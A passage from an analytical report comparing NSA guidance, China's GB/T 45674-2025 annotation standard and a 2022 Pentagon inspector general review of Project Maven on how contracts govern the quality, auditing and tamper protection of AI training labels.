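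The guidance is strongest on tampering. NSA recommends a signed record of changes that users can add to but not rewrite, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit the data. Buyers should also "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. These measures would make it much harder to alter a label file secretly, but they would not show whether the labels are correct, because a signature proves only who made a label.

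China has a more detailed standard for labelling itself, but it covers training data for generative AI, not military imagery. *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), from China's market regulator, SAMR, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" in its number, GB/T 45674-2025, means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory.

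Under the standard, the same person should not label and review the same task. People who did not work on a batch carry out random checks on it. The record of each correction identifies both people and includes both versions and their times. SAMR distinguishes functional labels, used to train a model to do tasks, from safety labels, used to train it to give acceptable answers. If more than 5 per cent of the safety labels fail inspection, the whole batch is void. The standard sets no such limit for functional labels, and no sample size.

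CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), its translation of the 2024 draft, that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The draft was stricter than the final standard in places. It barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task, whereas the final standard forbids only combining labelling with review. The draft also said that at least 30 per cent of certain training labels should concern safety, whereas the final standard recommends 3 per cent across the dataset.

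The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) is the best public account of how the department monitored Maven's suppliers, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It examined four contracts and a cooperative agreement that predate Scale AI's first defence contract. Officials met the contractors weekly and inspected the algorithms' performance after each round of testing. The inspector general found that this met the rules, but that the Maven team's measures and procedures were provisional and not formally written down, so lapses could occur as staff changed. The team then supplied written procedures.

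Each of those contracts had a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets the performance standards, the method of inspection and an "acceptable quality level". Error limits for each class would fit in such a plan. The public version of the report is heavily redacted and gives no figures for label accuracy. DoD OIG also cites its own 2020 audit, which found that four parts of the department and two contractors did not consistently protect the data for their AI projects.

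| Contract term | NSA guidance, 2025 | Chinese standard, 2025 | Maven report, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of who made and changed each label | Signed revisions and a permanent log | Names, times and both versions of each correction | No public detail |
| Test set from a separate team | Separate test data, but no separate team | Random checks by people outside the batch | No public detail |
| Error limits by class | None | 5% for safety labels, none by class | A quality level in each plan, not published |
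| Audit rights | Regular audits of training data | A checklist that buyers and outside assessors can use | Regular government inspections |
| Relabelling at the supplier's cost | None | Relabelling, but no rule on who pays | No public detail |

NGA has published no quality terms for Sequoia, such as an accuracy target or inspection method. The classified terms may include everything in the table, and they may define the 95 per cent accuracy that Enabled Intelligence advertises. NGA describes Scale's earlier bridge contract just as briefly, as a fixed-price contract for "high-quality data labels". A fixed price gives a supplier a reason to spend as little as possible on each label, unless the contract defines "high-quality" precisely enough for an inspector to reject a batch.
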